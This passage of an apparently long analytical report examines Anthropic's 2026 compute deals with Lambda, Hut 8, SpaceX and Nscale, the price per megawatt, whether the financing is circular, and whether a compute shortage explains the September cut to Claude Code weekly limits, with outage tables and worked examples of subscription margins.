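Hut 8 has confirmed the leases and the building schedule but hasn't named its tenant. It declined to do so in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), and in July Hut 8 (2026) described the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", one with a very strong credit rating. The Financial Times identified the tenant as Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the arrangement. The existence of the Lambda deal is well established, but the evidence for Nvidia's lease and the choice of site still comes from anonymous sources. The site is plausible because the reported 350 megawatts is almost exactly the size of one Beacon Point lease.

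### When will the site have power?

When Hut 8 announced the first lease in May, it expected the site to first receive power in the first quarter of 2027, according to IREI, a publisher of property investment news. In July, Hut 8 said this was still on schedule. On that schedule, the site would get electricity three and a half to six and a half months after the September cut.

When Anthropic can start using the site is less certain, partly because Hut 8 is building it in two phases and, according to The Energy Mag, the reports don't establish which one Anthropic will use. The 2027 date for first power applies to Phase 1. Hut 8 expects to deliver the first data hall of Phase 2 in the second quarter of 2028, at least 18 months after the cut.

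Phase 1 seems more likely. Anthropic obtains compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Counting from the end of August 2026, the Lambda compute would become available between August 2027 and February 2028, which is too early for Phase 2. This is weak evidence, because the lead time describes Anthropic's purchases in general, and Anthropic may have signed with Lambda well before the news came out.

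### From signature to live capacity

Data centres can take years to build, while customer demand arrives much faster, according to an article on financing AI infrastructure in The Information, a technology news site. Developers usually need a contract with a tenant before they can build, because they borrow against it. Lenders are more willing to finance a building if a tenant has already promised years of rent.

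After the deal is signed, the site needs power, a finished building, chips, a network and a period of testing. Developers work on several of these at once, so the delays don't simply add up, but one late stage can hold up all the work that depends on it.

Hut 8 has an agreement with the utility AEP Texas to draw 1,000 megawatts from the grid. The computing equipment will use up to 704 megawatts, and the rest presumably covers cooling, electrical losses and some reserve. A late grid connection would leave the computers idle even if the building were finished.

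The engineering company Jacobs has the construction contract for Phase 1, according to King & Spalding, Hut 8's law firm in the negotiations. Design changes during construction can cause delays. Hut 8 has already redesigned the first data hall to follow Nvidia's standard plan for large AI sites, which let it fit 57% more computing capacity on the same land and grid supply. It said in July that it had also bought the critical equipment with the longest delivery times.

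Lambda can't run chips until a hall has power and cooling. It has a reason not to take delivery long before then, since idle chips earn nothing and lose value as newer ones come out. But if the chips arrive late, the hall stands empty.

Technicians then have to connect the chips with fast cables and switches, because the largest models run across many chips at once. Until they finish, each machine can work only on its own.

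Finally, the operator runs the equipment at full load to find faulty chips, bad connections and weak cooling. If 1% of 100,000 chips were faulty, technicians would have to replace 1,000. Anthropic would also need to install its own software and check that Claude gives correct results on the new machines before using them for customers' requests.

A later Hut 8 deal gives a rough idea of how long it can take to build out a site that already has power. On 1 December 2026, the company disclosed an 18-year lease with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models, covering about 200 megawatts that already had power and a grid connection. Hut 8 expects to finish the build-out in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the disclosure, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026).

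If Anthropic is using Phase 1, adding the same interval to the date for first power at Beacon Point gives a start between May and October 2027. The actual start could be earlier, because Hut 8 is constructing the Texas building before the power arrives, or later, because installing and testing the chips may take longer than the build-out alone. Anthropic would probably receive the 350 megawatts one hall at a time.

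### The SpaceX deal came with working chips

Anthropic avoided most of this wait in its May 2026 deal with SpaceX, which gave it all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre SpaceX had already built and equipped. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, only slightly less than reported for the Lambda deal. Anthropic expected to have access within the month, and the higher five-hour limits took effect on the day it announced the deal.

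SpaceX published the terms in its S-1, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II. The fee was lower in May and June, while the capacity was being phased in. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic could lose the SpaceX capacity on three months' notice, long before a replacement site would be ready, so it was a risky basis for a permanent promise to subscribers. Anthropic still made the increase in its five-hour limits permanent, which suggests that it expected the arrangement to last or had other capacity to fall back on. It later signed more SpaceX deals, and by October the series was worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

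### What does a megawatt cost?

Spread evenly over six years, $35 billion is about $5.8 billion a year, or roughly $16.7 million a year for each of the 350 megawatts.

Rent makes up roughly a tenth of what Anthropic will pay Lambda. Hut 8's lease for 352 megawatts averages about $650 million a year, or $1.9 million per megawatt. The rest has to cover electricity, the cost of running the site, any profit for Lambda and Nvidia, and the chips, which are probably the largest part. At full use, Anthropic's price works out at about $1.90 per kilowatt-hour, many times the cost of the electricity.

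The Nscale deal costs almost the same per megawatt. Anthropic agreed to pay about $45 billion over six years for around 460 megawatts in the first building of Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is $7.5 billion a year, or $16.3 million per megawatt each year. The two deals' prices per megawatt may not be strictly comparable, because some companies count only the power that reaches the computers and others include cooling.

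| Deal | First made public | Capacity | Average price per year | Price per megawatt per year | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 6 May 2026 | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus an unstated amount at Colossus II | $15 billion | Unknown | May 2026 |
| Nscale | 26 August 2026 | About 460 MW | $7.5 billion | $16.3 million | End of 2027 |
| Lambda | 31 August 2026 | About 350 MW | $5.8 billion | $16.7 million | 2027 or 2028, depending on the phase |

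The SpaceX row covers only the terms that SpaceX disclosed in May. The $15 billion a year pays for 300 megawatts and an unknown amount of capacity at Colossus II. The price per megawatt is therefore less than $50 million a year, or three times the Lambda price, but it isn't possible to say how much less, or whether Anthropic paid extra for capacity it could use immediately.

Anthropic may not have to pay Lambda until the Texas site is working. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, meaning it must pay minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. But the money is due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If the Lambda contract works the same way, Anthropic will pay less than the average at first, while the halls are still opening.

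### Where the "$80 billion" comes from

Some coverage of the Lambda deal, including Vested Finance's investor forum post *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal*, gave a figure of $80 billion. That figure combines the $35 billion Lambda deal with the $45 billion Nscale deal, which became public within five days of each other. Together they would provide about 810 megawatts and cost $13.3 billion a year once both were fully running.

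The $80 billion is only part of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on compute. AFP counted at least $135 billion of deals in 2026 alone by the start of September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 later put its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, about eleven times the $80 billion.

Bloomberg reported the Nscale agreement on 26 August, three days before Anthropic announced the cut, so subscribers could already have read about one very large purchase when they learned their limits would fall. That purchase couldn't have helped them that autumn, because Nscale's building isn't due to open until the end of 2027.

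### Is the deal circular?

Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic, sells Lambda the chips, and reportedly holds the lease on the building. Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* calls this "circularity" and says it has drawn attention in other AI infrastructure deals this year.

The worry is that a supplier can help create its own sales. Nvidia invests in a cloud company and an AI developer, the developer orders computing from the cloud company, and the cloud company spends part of the proceeds on Nvidia chips. Investors may mistake the increase in Nvidia's sales for independent demand. The arrangement also concentrates risk. If Anthropic needed less compute than it expected, Nvidia could lose chip orders while its two investments lost value, and Nvidia would still owe rent on the building.

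Nvidia's investment in Lambda is too small to have paid for much of this deal. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia took part in a $480 million funding round in February 2025. Even if Nvidia had supplied all of it, that would be only 1.4% of the $35 billion. Nvidia's separate investment in Anthropic could matter more.

The lease is more substantial help. Hut 8 raised $4.25 billion from bond investors to build Phase 1, and those investors depend on the tenant's rent. Their loan is much safer if the tenant has a top credit rating than if it is a young cloud company. The Information describes a similar arrangement, in which Meta promised to buy any computing that the cloud company Nebius could not sell to others, so that Nebius could use Meta's credit to borrow. Nvidia is in effect acting as a guarantor. Guarantees are common in construction finance and don't mean the demand is false.

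Epoch AI, a research institute, has evidence that outside investors will lend against Anthropic's promises without such help. In a separate deal, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, supported $30 billion of the debt, and lenders accepted the other $4.5 billion without its support. Epoch AI thinks the support mainly lowered the interest rate.

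That answers only part of the criticism. Investors were willing to lend the unsupported 13%, but that doesn't show they would have financed the whole amount on similar terms. The Texas deal also involved different chips and a different guarantor.

Whether the demand is real depends mainly on whether people and firms buy enough Claude to cover the Lambda bill. If they do, the money comes from outside the circle, whatever Nvidia's role. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twice the Lambda contract's yearly cost, so it clearly has paying customers. But Anthropic has many other bills, and most of the payments to Lambda fall due after 2027, when its revenue could be much higher or lower.

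Nvidia's risk lasts longer than Anthropic's commitment, because the reported lease runs for 15 years and Anthropic's contract for six. If both started at the same time and Anthropic used one phase, a little over $6 billion of rent would still be due after Anthropic's contract ended. The companies haven't disclosed who would pay that rent if Anthropic left.

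## Was Anthropic short of live capacity in August and September 2026?

Anthropic probably had enough compute overall but too little set aside for serving customers. In August 2026 it warned that capacity was tight, a few months after customers' use of its models had grown far more than it had planned for. But it was spending much more on research than on serving customers, and moving a small part of the research compute to customers would probably have been enough to keep the 150-unit limit.

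### What Anthropic said

Anthropic warned about capacity on 18 August. Eleven days later, according to Saini, it based the new limit on what it could sustainably provide. The two posts that Reece copied out don't mention capacity, and Anthropic gave no reason for choosing 125 units over 150.

"Sustainably" could refer to either of two problems. Anthropic may not have had enough chips running to give subscribers 150 units every week, or it may have had the chips and decided that subscriptions didn't earn enough to justify using them that way. Vonk leaned towards a shortage of chips, inferring from the string of short extensions that somebody at Anthropic was reassessing every few weeks how much usage it could offer.

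In its S-1, Anthropic wrote that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Forlini reported that Anthropic also wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of that compute and compete with it, could put their own needs first. These passages are warnings to investors about what could go wrong, not an admission that Anthropic ran short in August.

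### Forecasts that proved too low

AI developers often have to buy compute before they know how much their customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained in April. Buying too much reduces their margins, while buying too little forces them to turn work away and may send customers to a rival.

Anthropic bought too little computing capacity for the start of 2026. It had expected usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to *Anthropic Chief Admits Explosive Q1 Growth Nearly Broke Computing Capacity*, a market news summary. Usage would grow about 1.8-fold each quarter at the expected rate and about threefold at the actual one, so by the end of March it would have been about 68% above plan. After a second quarter at the same pace, it would have been 2.8 times the plan.

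Funding couldn't quickly close a capacity gap like that. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) estimated in May that the $65 billion pledged by Google and Amazon would take 18 to 24 months to turn into live capacity.

Outsiders could see the shortage by April. Nolan reported on an internal memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief said Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. Other companies were rationing too. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand the previous November.

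Customers also came to need more compute per task. Coding agents build up very long conversations, and LongYield estimates that a request of one million tokens takes four to eight times as much compute as one of 128,000. New models probably added to this. Anthropic let Max subscribers spend only half their limits on Fable 5, which suggests it was expensive to run. Customers also adopt new models quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. None of these sources gives the cost of running any particular model, so any estimate of how much new models added would be a guess.

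### What came online after April?

Anthropic added a lot of capacity between April and August, so the April shortage doesn't prove there was one in August. The clearest example is the 300 megawatts or more at SpaceX's Colossus 1. Anthropic should have had all of it by the August warning, according to the schedule in the filing that Willison quotes.

Spending gives a rough measure of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first, so spending rose by about two thirds. Revenue grew faster, more than doubling from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion over the same period.

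22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent deals at about $16 million a year per megawatt. At that price, Anthropic's spending of $5.6 billion a quarter would pay for 1,400 megawatts, and Colossus 1 would account for about a fifth of that. The real total may have been higher, since older chips should be cheaper to rent. But it was probably well below the 3,800 to 4,500 megawatts that LongYield gave in May as Anthropic's current capacity. At 22V's price, that much would have cost at least $61 billion a year, nearly three times what Anthropic was spending. LongYield probably counted some capacity that Anthropic had contracted but could not yet use.

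Less is known about the other suppliers. In April, Anthropic told Fortune that an expanded partnership with Amazon and Google would bring "significant new capacity online in the coming months". LongYield expected new Amazon and Google chips in late 2026 or 2027. None of these sources gives a figure for how much capacity was running by September.

Rijo's report on the amended S-1 links Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss to $5 billion of short-term compute. Companies often use short contracts to cover a shortage until long-term sites open, so this spending is some of the better evidence that Anthropic still needed more compute than it had. It doesn't show whether the extra compute went to customers or research.

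An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller AI developers because it buys from many suppliers, but that it may still have to limit usage when sites open late. This explains how a shortage could arise, but it isn't evidence that one did in August.

### Outages before and after the cut

A company short of compute may have more outages, because a surge in requests can overwhelm its chips. Anthropic publishes the share of the previous 90 days that each service was working. The table compares the figures published on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) with those published on 26 August (Anthropic, 2026), three days before Anthropic announced the cut. The hours are calculated from the percentages.

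| Service | Uptime, 90 days to 10 June | Hours lost | Uptime, 90 days to 26 August | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 99.02% | 21 | 99.38% | 13 |
| API | 99.17% | 18 | 99.46% | 12 |
| Claude chat (claude.ai) | 98.82% | 25 | 99.36% | 14 |

Claude Code lost over a third fewer hours in the later period, even though subscribers had the promotional limit throughout. The earlier period began in mid-March and included the worst of the spring shortage. On this measure, Anthropic coped better with a 150-unit limit in summer than with a 100-unit limit in spring.

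However, the 90-day average obscures a run of errors in August. Between 12 and 24 August, Anthropic reported eight episodes of errors affecting one or more of its models. One lasted from 16:11 to 18:23 UTC on 18 August, the day of the capacity warning. Another lasted nearly three hours on the morning of 24 August, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

Four of the eight began during the weekday hours that Anthropic had defined as its peak in March, 12:00 to 18:00 UTC in summer. Those hours make up 18% of the week, so one or two would be expected by chance. This fits with overloading, but engineers may also change the software more often on weekdays, and those changes can cause failures.

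The errors then mostly stopped, while the promotion was still running. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), an independent copy of Anthropic's incident notices, lists only one episode of model errors between 25 August and 13 September, an 18-minute problem with Sonnet 5 on 3 September. It lists four between 14 September and 7 October, after the limit had fallen. One came the day after the cut. Anthropic said another, on 22 September, affected several models for 80 minutes. All the main services also failed for about an hour on 29 September. Pingoru was still logging errors across several models in late October.

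If subscribers' heavy use had been causing the errors, the errors should have become rarer after the cut rather than before it. But the numbers are small, and Pingoru's copy is incomplete. It leaves out the long episode of 24 August, so it may also have missed others during the quiet weeks.

Anthropic didn't blame a lack of capacity in any of the notices from 12 August to 7 October. It gave no cause in most of them, and in the rest it named causes such as a fault at a cloud provider on 28 August or a Windows update in September.

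This doesn't rule out a shortage. Anthropic doesn't post ordinary overload errors on its status page, so the record may omit the times when capacity was tightest. Usage limits also exist partly to prevent overload, so a company that is short of compute can still have good uptime if it lowers its customers' limits early enough.

### Serving and research use the same chips

Anthropic has to divide its compute between customers and research. LongYield explains that training a large model requires many chips with very fast connections between them, while separate groups of chips can each answer customers' requests. Chips that Anthropic uses for training can therefore often serve customers too. Anthropic has also spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, according to Forlini. This should make it easier to move capacity between the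 two uses.

Most of Anthropic's computing spending went to research. Kahn reported for Fortune that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers (its cost of revenue). The $12.1 billion total is more than the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes gives for compute and infrastructure. The table shows what each total would mean.

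| First half of 2026 | If $9.7 billion was all research compute | If $8.945 billion was all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Research | $9.7 billion | About $6.5 billion |
| Total | $12.1 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Serving as a share of the total | 20% | 27% |
| Total left for the first quarter | $6.5 billion | $3.3 billion |

EconoTimes' total is more likely to be right. If Fortune's figures both covered only compute, Anthropic's compute costs would have fallen from $6.5 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second, just as SpaceX's chips arrived and revenue more than doubled. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

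The $2.4 billion figure is better supported, because subtracting it from first-half revenue of $16.3 billion leaves the 85% margin that Palazzolo reported in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. On either version, serving took between a fifth and just over a quarter of the money.

On these figures, the September cut could have saved at most about $0.4 billion, or about 6% of the $6.5 billion that went to research. That assumes Claude Code subscribers accounted for all $2.4 billion of serving and always used their whole weekly limit, so that the cut reduced their use by a sixth. The real saving must have been lower, because many subscribers never reach the limit and about 80% of revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use.

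So Anthropic could probably have kept the limit at 150 by giving up a few per cent of its research compute. The cut looks more like a choice about how to divide its compute than a sign that it couldn't serve subscribers, though Anthropic only faced that choice because it didn't have enough compute for everything it wanted to do.

This estimate is uncertain. The accounts cover January to June, and both amounts had probably grown by September. Anthropic may also record some serving, such as for free users or its own staff, as another kind of cost, and including it would raise the 6%. Half-year totals also don't show whether capacity ran short at peak hours, and Anthropic may not be able to borrow chips from a training run for a few hours without disrupting it.

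Anthropic also had good reasons to protect research. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, delaying the next model could cost more than disappointing some subscribers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. A company that believes this will be reluctant to give research compute to customers, even when they complain.

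Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so the company could have paid for more compute that autumn if it had found any ready to use and thought it worth the price.

### Reasons to doubt a shortage

Anthropic's growth slowed just as it was warning about capacity. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to weaker demand, saying that users disliked several recent Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Fable's data retention rules may have put off some customers. Other people say business is always slower in summer. If these explanations are right, Anthropic should have had more capacity for its subscribers than it expected.

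But revenue is a poor guide to how heavily the chips were used. A subscriber who runs Claude Code twice as much pays the same fee, so subscribers' use could have grown quickly while revenue from them didn't grow. A shortage can also limit revenue, because a company can't sell compute it doesn't have. And growth of 45% a quarter is still fast. At that rate, revenue would be 4.4 times as large after a year.

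Cutting the weekly limit was also a little odd if Anthropic's problem was too few chips at busy times. In March it had tightened the five-hour limit during peak hours only. In September it left that limit alone and cut the weekly one, which saves compute at all hours. This makes more sense if Anthropic wanted subscribers to use less compute overall, perhaps to save money or to leave more for research. A lower weekly limit would still have reduced the load at peak hours, though less directly, because people who run agents day and night add to it.

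Paddo explains the cut without a new shortage and blames the confusion on people who took 150 units as the baseline. On this view, Anthropic ended a promotion that had run for too long and kept half of the increase. That would also mean Anthropic's supply had improved, since it now promised 125 units permanently, up from 100 in the spring. This reading is compatible with the August warning, because Anthropic could have had more compute than in May and still not enough to guarantee 150 units in its busiest weeks.

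## Why limit subscribers rather than customers who pay per token?

Anthropic earns more when customers who pay per token use Claude more. A subscriber pays the same fee regardless of use, so each extra request raises Anthropic's costs but not its revenue. That makes subscribers the obvious customers to limit when compute is scarce. How much Anthropic gains from limiting them depends on which subscribers reach the cap and how else Anthropic could use the chips.

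### The limit as a price

Paddo argues that a company selling a flat subscription can in practice adjust its price only by changing how much usage the fee buys, because the fee itself is public and hard to change. On this view, the larger five-hour sessions, the summer promotion and the September cut were all price changes, though the fees stayed the same.

On a $200 plan, a subscriber who used all 150 units each week got 600 units in a four-week month, at 33 cents each. With a limit of 125, they get 500 units at 40 cents each, a 20% rise. Someone who uses 80 units a week pays 62.5 cents per unit before and after the cut. The cut therefore raised the price only for subscribers who had been paying the least per unit.

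These are average prices. A subscriber pays nothing extra for each request until they reach the limit, then the full API rate if they use credits. Lowering the limit makes heavy users start paying per token earlier in the week.

### A few heavy users can decide a plan's profit

What Anthropic earns from one subscriber in a month is

margin = fee − (units used × cost per unit)

A subscriber pays a fixed fee, so Anthropic's margin shrinks as they use more and turns negative once the cost of serving them exceeds the fee. The weekly limit caps how much Anthropic can lose on any one subscriber.

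Anthropic doesn't publish its cost per unit, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a unit costs Anthropic $0.60 and 100 people subscribe to the $200 plan. Ninety of them each use 70 units a week, which costs Anthropic $168 a month per subscriber and leaves a margin of $32. The other ten each use as much as the limit allows, or 500 units a week if there is no limit.

| Weekly limit | Monthly cost of one heavy user | Margin on one heavy user | Profit on all 100 subscribers |
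|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | −$1,000 | −$7,120 |
| 150 | $360 | −$160 | $1,280 |
| 125 | $300 | −$100 | $1,880 |
| 100 | $240 | −$40 | $2,480 |

Without a weekly limit, ten of the 100 subscribers would turn a profitable plan into a heavy loss. Cutting the limit from 150 to 125 raises the profit by nearly half, and the other 90 subscribers never notice.

The table assumes that nobody cancels. If a heavy user leaves, the plan's profit goes up. A reader commenting on programmer Kent Beck's newsletter argues that rivals may lose money on the dissatisfied users they win, since those are the heaviest ones. The risk to Anthropic is losing light users. In the example, 19 of them cancelling would erase the gain from the cut, and some might cancel over the announcement even though the limit doesn't affect them.

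### $12,000 of tokens for $800

Paddo quotes a Hacker News commenter who pays $800 a month for several Max 20x accounts and estimates that the accounts use about $12,000 of tokens at API rates, or 15 times the fee. This is one person's estimate, and someone who needs several $200 accounts is not a typical subscriber. Paddo acknowledges that the true multiple might be closer to eight.

If the estimate is right and the commenter was using the whole promotional limit, each $200 account used $3,000 of tokens a month. Buying back the sixth that Anthropic removed in September would cost $500 a month per account in usage credits, or about $270 at the lower multiple. Heavy users in this position would probably do less work or open another account before paying that.

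But $12,000 is the list price, and Anthropic's cost is much lower. MindStudio cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Anthropic's margin on serving its models had reached 70%, up from 38% a year earlier. At that margin, the tokens would cost Anthropic $3,600. At the 85% margin implied by Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, they would cost $1,800. Either way, Anthropic would lose money on the commenter. It would break even at a cost of 6.7 cents per dollar of list price.

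The real cost could be some way below $1,800. The 85% margin is an average that includes subscriptions, so if subscribers pay less per token than API customers, the margin on tokens sold at list price must be higher than 85%. Estimates like the commenter's also depend heavily on how Anthropic prices cached text, which makes up most of what a coding agent reads. Reading from the cache cost a tenth as much as fresh input for an older model in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, but it costs a fortieth as much for the newest Fable model. A long coding session can therefore have a much lower list price than it would under the older ratio, even if the chips do similar work.

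### The sales Anthropic gives up

When every chip is busy, Anthropic can't sell the chip time a subscriber uses through the API. The cost of that subscriber is then the API revenue Anthropic loses, rather than what it spends to serve them, which is how this report has measured the cost so far.

The 50-request coding session from earlier shows the difference. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of the company's newest public model as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Output costs more because of how the models work, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst note. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. Suppose that the model writes 25,000 tokens during the session, and that storing new text in the cache costs a quarter more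 than plain input, as it did for older models. An API customer would then pay:

- $0.49 for 2.45 million tokens read from the cache
- $1.00 for 100,000 new tokens
- $1.00 for 25,000 tokens of output

The total is $2.49. Without the cache it would be $21.40.

Suppose a subscriber on a $200 plan runs 200 of these sessions a month, the most the limit allows. An API customer would pay $498 for the same work. Anthropic's cost of serving the subscriber depends on how busy the chips are.

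| Situation | Cost of serving the subscriber | Margin on the $200 fee | Monthly gain from cutting their use by a sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are full and API customers are waiting | $498 | −$298 | $83 |
| Anthropic can buy less compute if it needs less (cost is 30% of list price) | $149 | $51 | $25 |
| Anthropic has already paid for chips that would otherwise stand idle | Almost nothing | Almost $200 | Almost nothing |

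Even a subscriber who is profitable in the accounts can cause a large loss when API customers are queuing, because Anthropic could sell the same computing capacity to those customers for much more. This is the best economic argument for cutting subscribers' limits during a shortage.

This explanation probably fits September 2026 only in part. It assumes that serving subscribers would have forced Anthropic to turn away API customers. The API's outages and overload errors that summer did turn some away, but the outages were too short to cost Anthropic much of a quarter's sales. If the chips it took from subscribers went to research instead, keeping the limit at 150 would have meant somewhat less progress on the next model, and outsiders can't put a price on that. And while Anthropic could still rent more chips at short notice, as it did that quarter, serving a subscriber cost it the rent on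 those chips rather than a lost sale.

The last row of the table could matter more in future. As Kahn pointed out in Fortune, Anthropic is committed to paying for its compute, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand weakened, Anthropic would have idle chips, and raising the limits would cost it very little.

### Moves towards per-token billing

Anthropic had moved some heavy use off flat fees before the September cut. Since April 2026, it has charged API rates for all use under new Enterprise contracts. According to Sacra's profile of Anthropic, the self-service version costs $20 per seat per month on annual billing and requires at least 20 seats, so a company pays at least $400 a month before usage charges.

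Per-token billing suits large companies because their employees use Claude unevenly. On average, enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month, while developers using Claude Code cost $150 to $250 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A flat fee of $100 would overcharge most of the first group and undercharge most of the second.

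Also in April, Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their allowance in outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Schmalbach writes in *Anthropic is Preparing for IPO and We Should Be Worried* that Anthropic said these tools strained its compute and engineering resources. Subscribers could still connect the tools to Claude if they paid API rates.

Anthropic announced a broader change on 14 May, planned for 15 June, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that tracks AI prices. It covered automated use, meaning Claude requests that come from a program rather than a person typing. Developers make such requests with the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, or with the command "claude -p", which runs a single prompt and returns the output. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users that automated use would no longer count towards subscription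 limits. It would instead draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x, after which users would pay API rates.

For heavy users, this would have been a far larger cut than the one in September. If an account really used $3,000 of tokens a month, all of it through automation, a $200 credit would have covered a fifteenth of that. Flat fees also work worst for automated use, because a script can run until it reaches the cap, while people who type their requests have to stop to read and sleep. But Schmalbach objected that "claude -p" is an ordinary way of working, and that developers use it in short scripts and code reviews as well as in large jobs.

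The change never took effect. Anthropic "paused" it on 15 June, so it could return. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that automated use still counts towards subscription limits. On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its larger plans. The pricing page lists $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra, the same amounts as in the June change. The October credits come on top of the subscription, whereas the June credits would have replaced part of it. Pro subscribers, who would have received $20 under the June change, get no credit.

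Some analysts expected flat-fee plans to shrink further or disappear. Before the S-1 came out, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that investors would not tolerate AI use that was still "partially subsidized". In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes expected Anthropic to drop subscriptions altogether. So far, enterprise billing and the rules for Fable 5 on Pro have moved in that direction, but the pause in June and the credits in October made subscriptions more generous than Anthropic had planned.

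### Why be generous at all?

A subscription that loses money can still make money overall if it brings in other customers. A developer who likes Claude Code at home may recommend it at work, and the employer then pays by the token. Sacra describes the included usage as this kind of entry point, with customers spending more as they delegate more work. Customers who pay by use already provide nearly four fifths of Anthropic's revenue.

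Twenty developers at $150 to $250 each a month would bring in $3,000 to $5,000, leaving $2,100 to $3,500 after serving costs at a 70% margin. If each heavy subscriber loses Anthropic $100 a month, as in the invented example, one such employer would cover the losses on 21 to 35 of them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often this happens, and many of those employers might have bought Claude anyway.

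Individual subscribers may also be useful to Anthropic as a source of training data. Its pricing page lists model training as "opt-out" for individual plans and "none by default" for business plans.

Competition is another reason for generosity. OpenAI had relaxed its own limits in July, and Willison reports that OpenAI copied Anthropic's API credits almost exactly in late October. But matching rivals could be expensive. PitchBook argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of providing the service and that borrowed money covers the difference.

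Generous limits may also win less loyalty than they seem to. Paddo writes that many professionals now pay for three or four AI plans at once. When Anthropic cuts a limit, they keep their subscriptions and do more of their work on OpenAI's Codex, which they already pay for. For a company short of chips, this is not such a bad outcome in the short run, because the company keeps the fee and serves fewer tokens. The danger is that these developers then recommend Codex to their employers.

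### Other ways to ration

Anthropic could have kept the limit at 150 and raised the price. On the $200 plan, a fee of $240 would have given the same 40 cents per unit. But light users, who are the profitable ones, would have had to pay it too. The increase would also have freed few chips, because most subscribers who stayed would have used as much as before.

Queueing requests at busy times frees chips without reducing anyone's weekly limit. Anthropic already does a mild version of this by giving priority at those times to every paid plan except Pro. Waiting is a bigger nuisance in Claude Code than in chat because an agent has to finish each step before starting the next. A delay of 30 seconds per request would add 25 minutes to a 50-request session.

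API customers can choose how long to wait. Anthropic charges them half price for batch processing, which returns results later, and double for a fast mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as quickly. Batches suit work that divides into independent pieces, such as summarising a thousand documents, but are of little use to a coding agent that needs each result before it can take its next step.

Off-peak discounts like the one in March are the most precise way to relieve a shortage at peak times, since they move work to hours when chips are idle and subscribers lose only some convenience. They would have helped much less in September if Anthropic wanted the chips for research, which can also run at night.

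More efficient models are the only remedy that gives subscribers more work for the same compute. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5, released later in September, cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If each task also used 40% less of a subscriber's allowance, 125 units with the new model would do as much work as 208 with the old one, well above the summer level. That assumption is very uncertain, because the 40% describes what customers pay and Anthropic hasn't said how the new model counts towards the limits. More efficient models also encourage people to use more, and Anthropic couldn't release one on demand when it needed chips in August.

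A lower weekly limit was blunter than these, because it discourages work at quiet hours as much as at busy ones. But it was quick to introduce and did not affect most subscribers, and anyone who needed more could buy credits.

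## What do Anthropic's accounts say about its economics?

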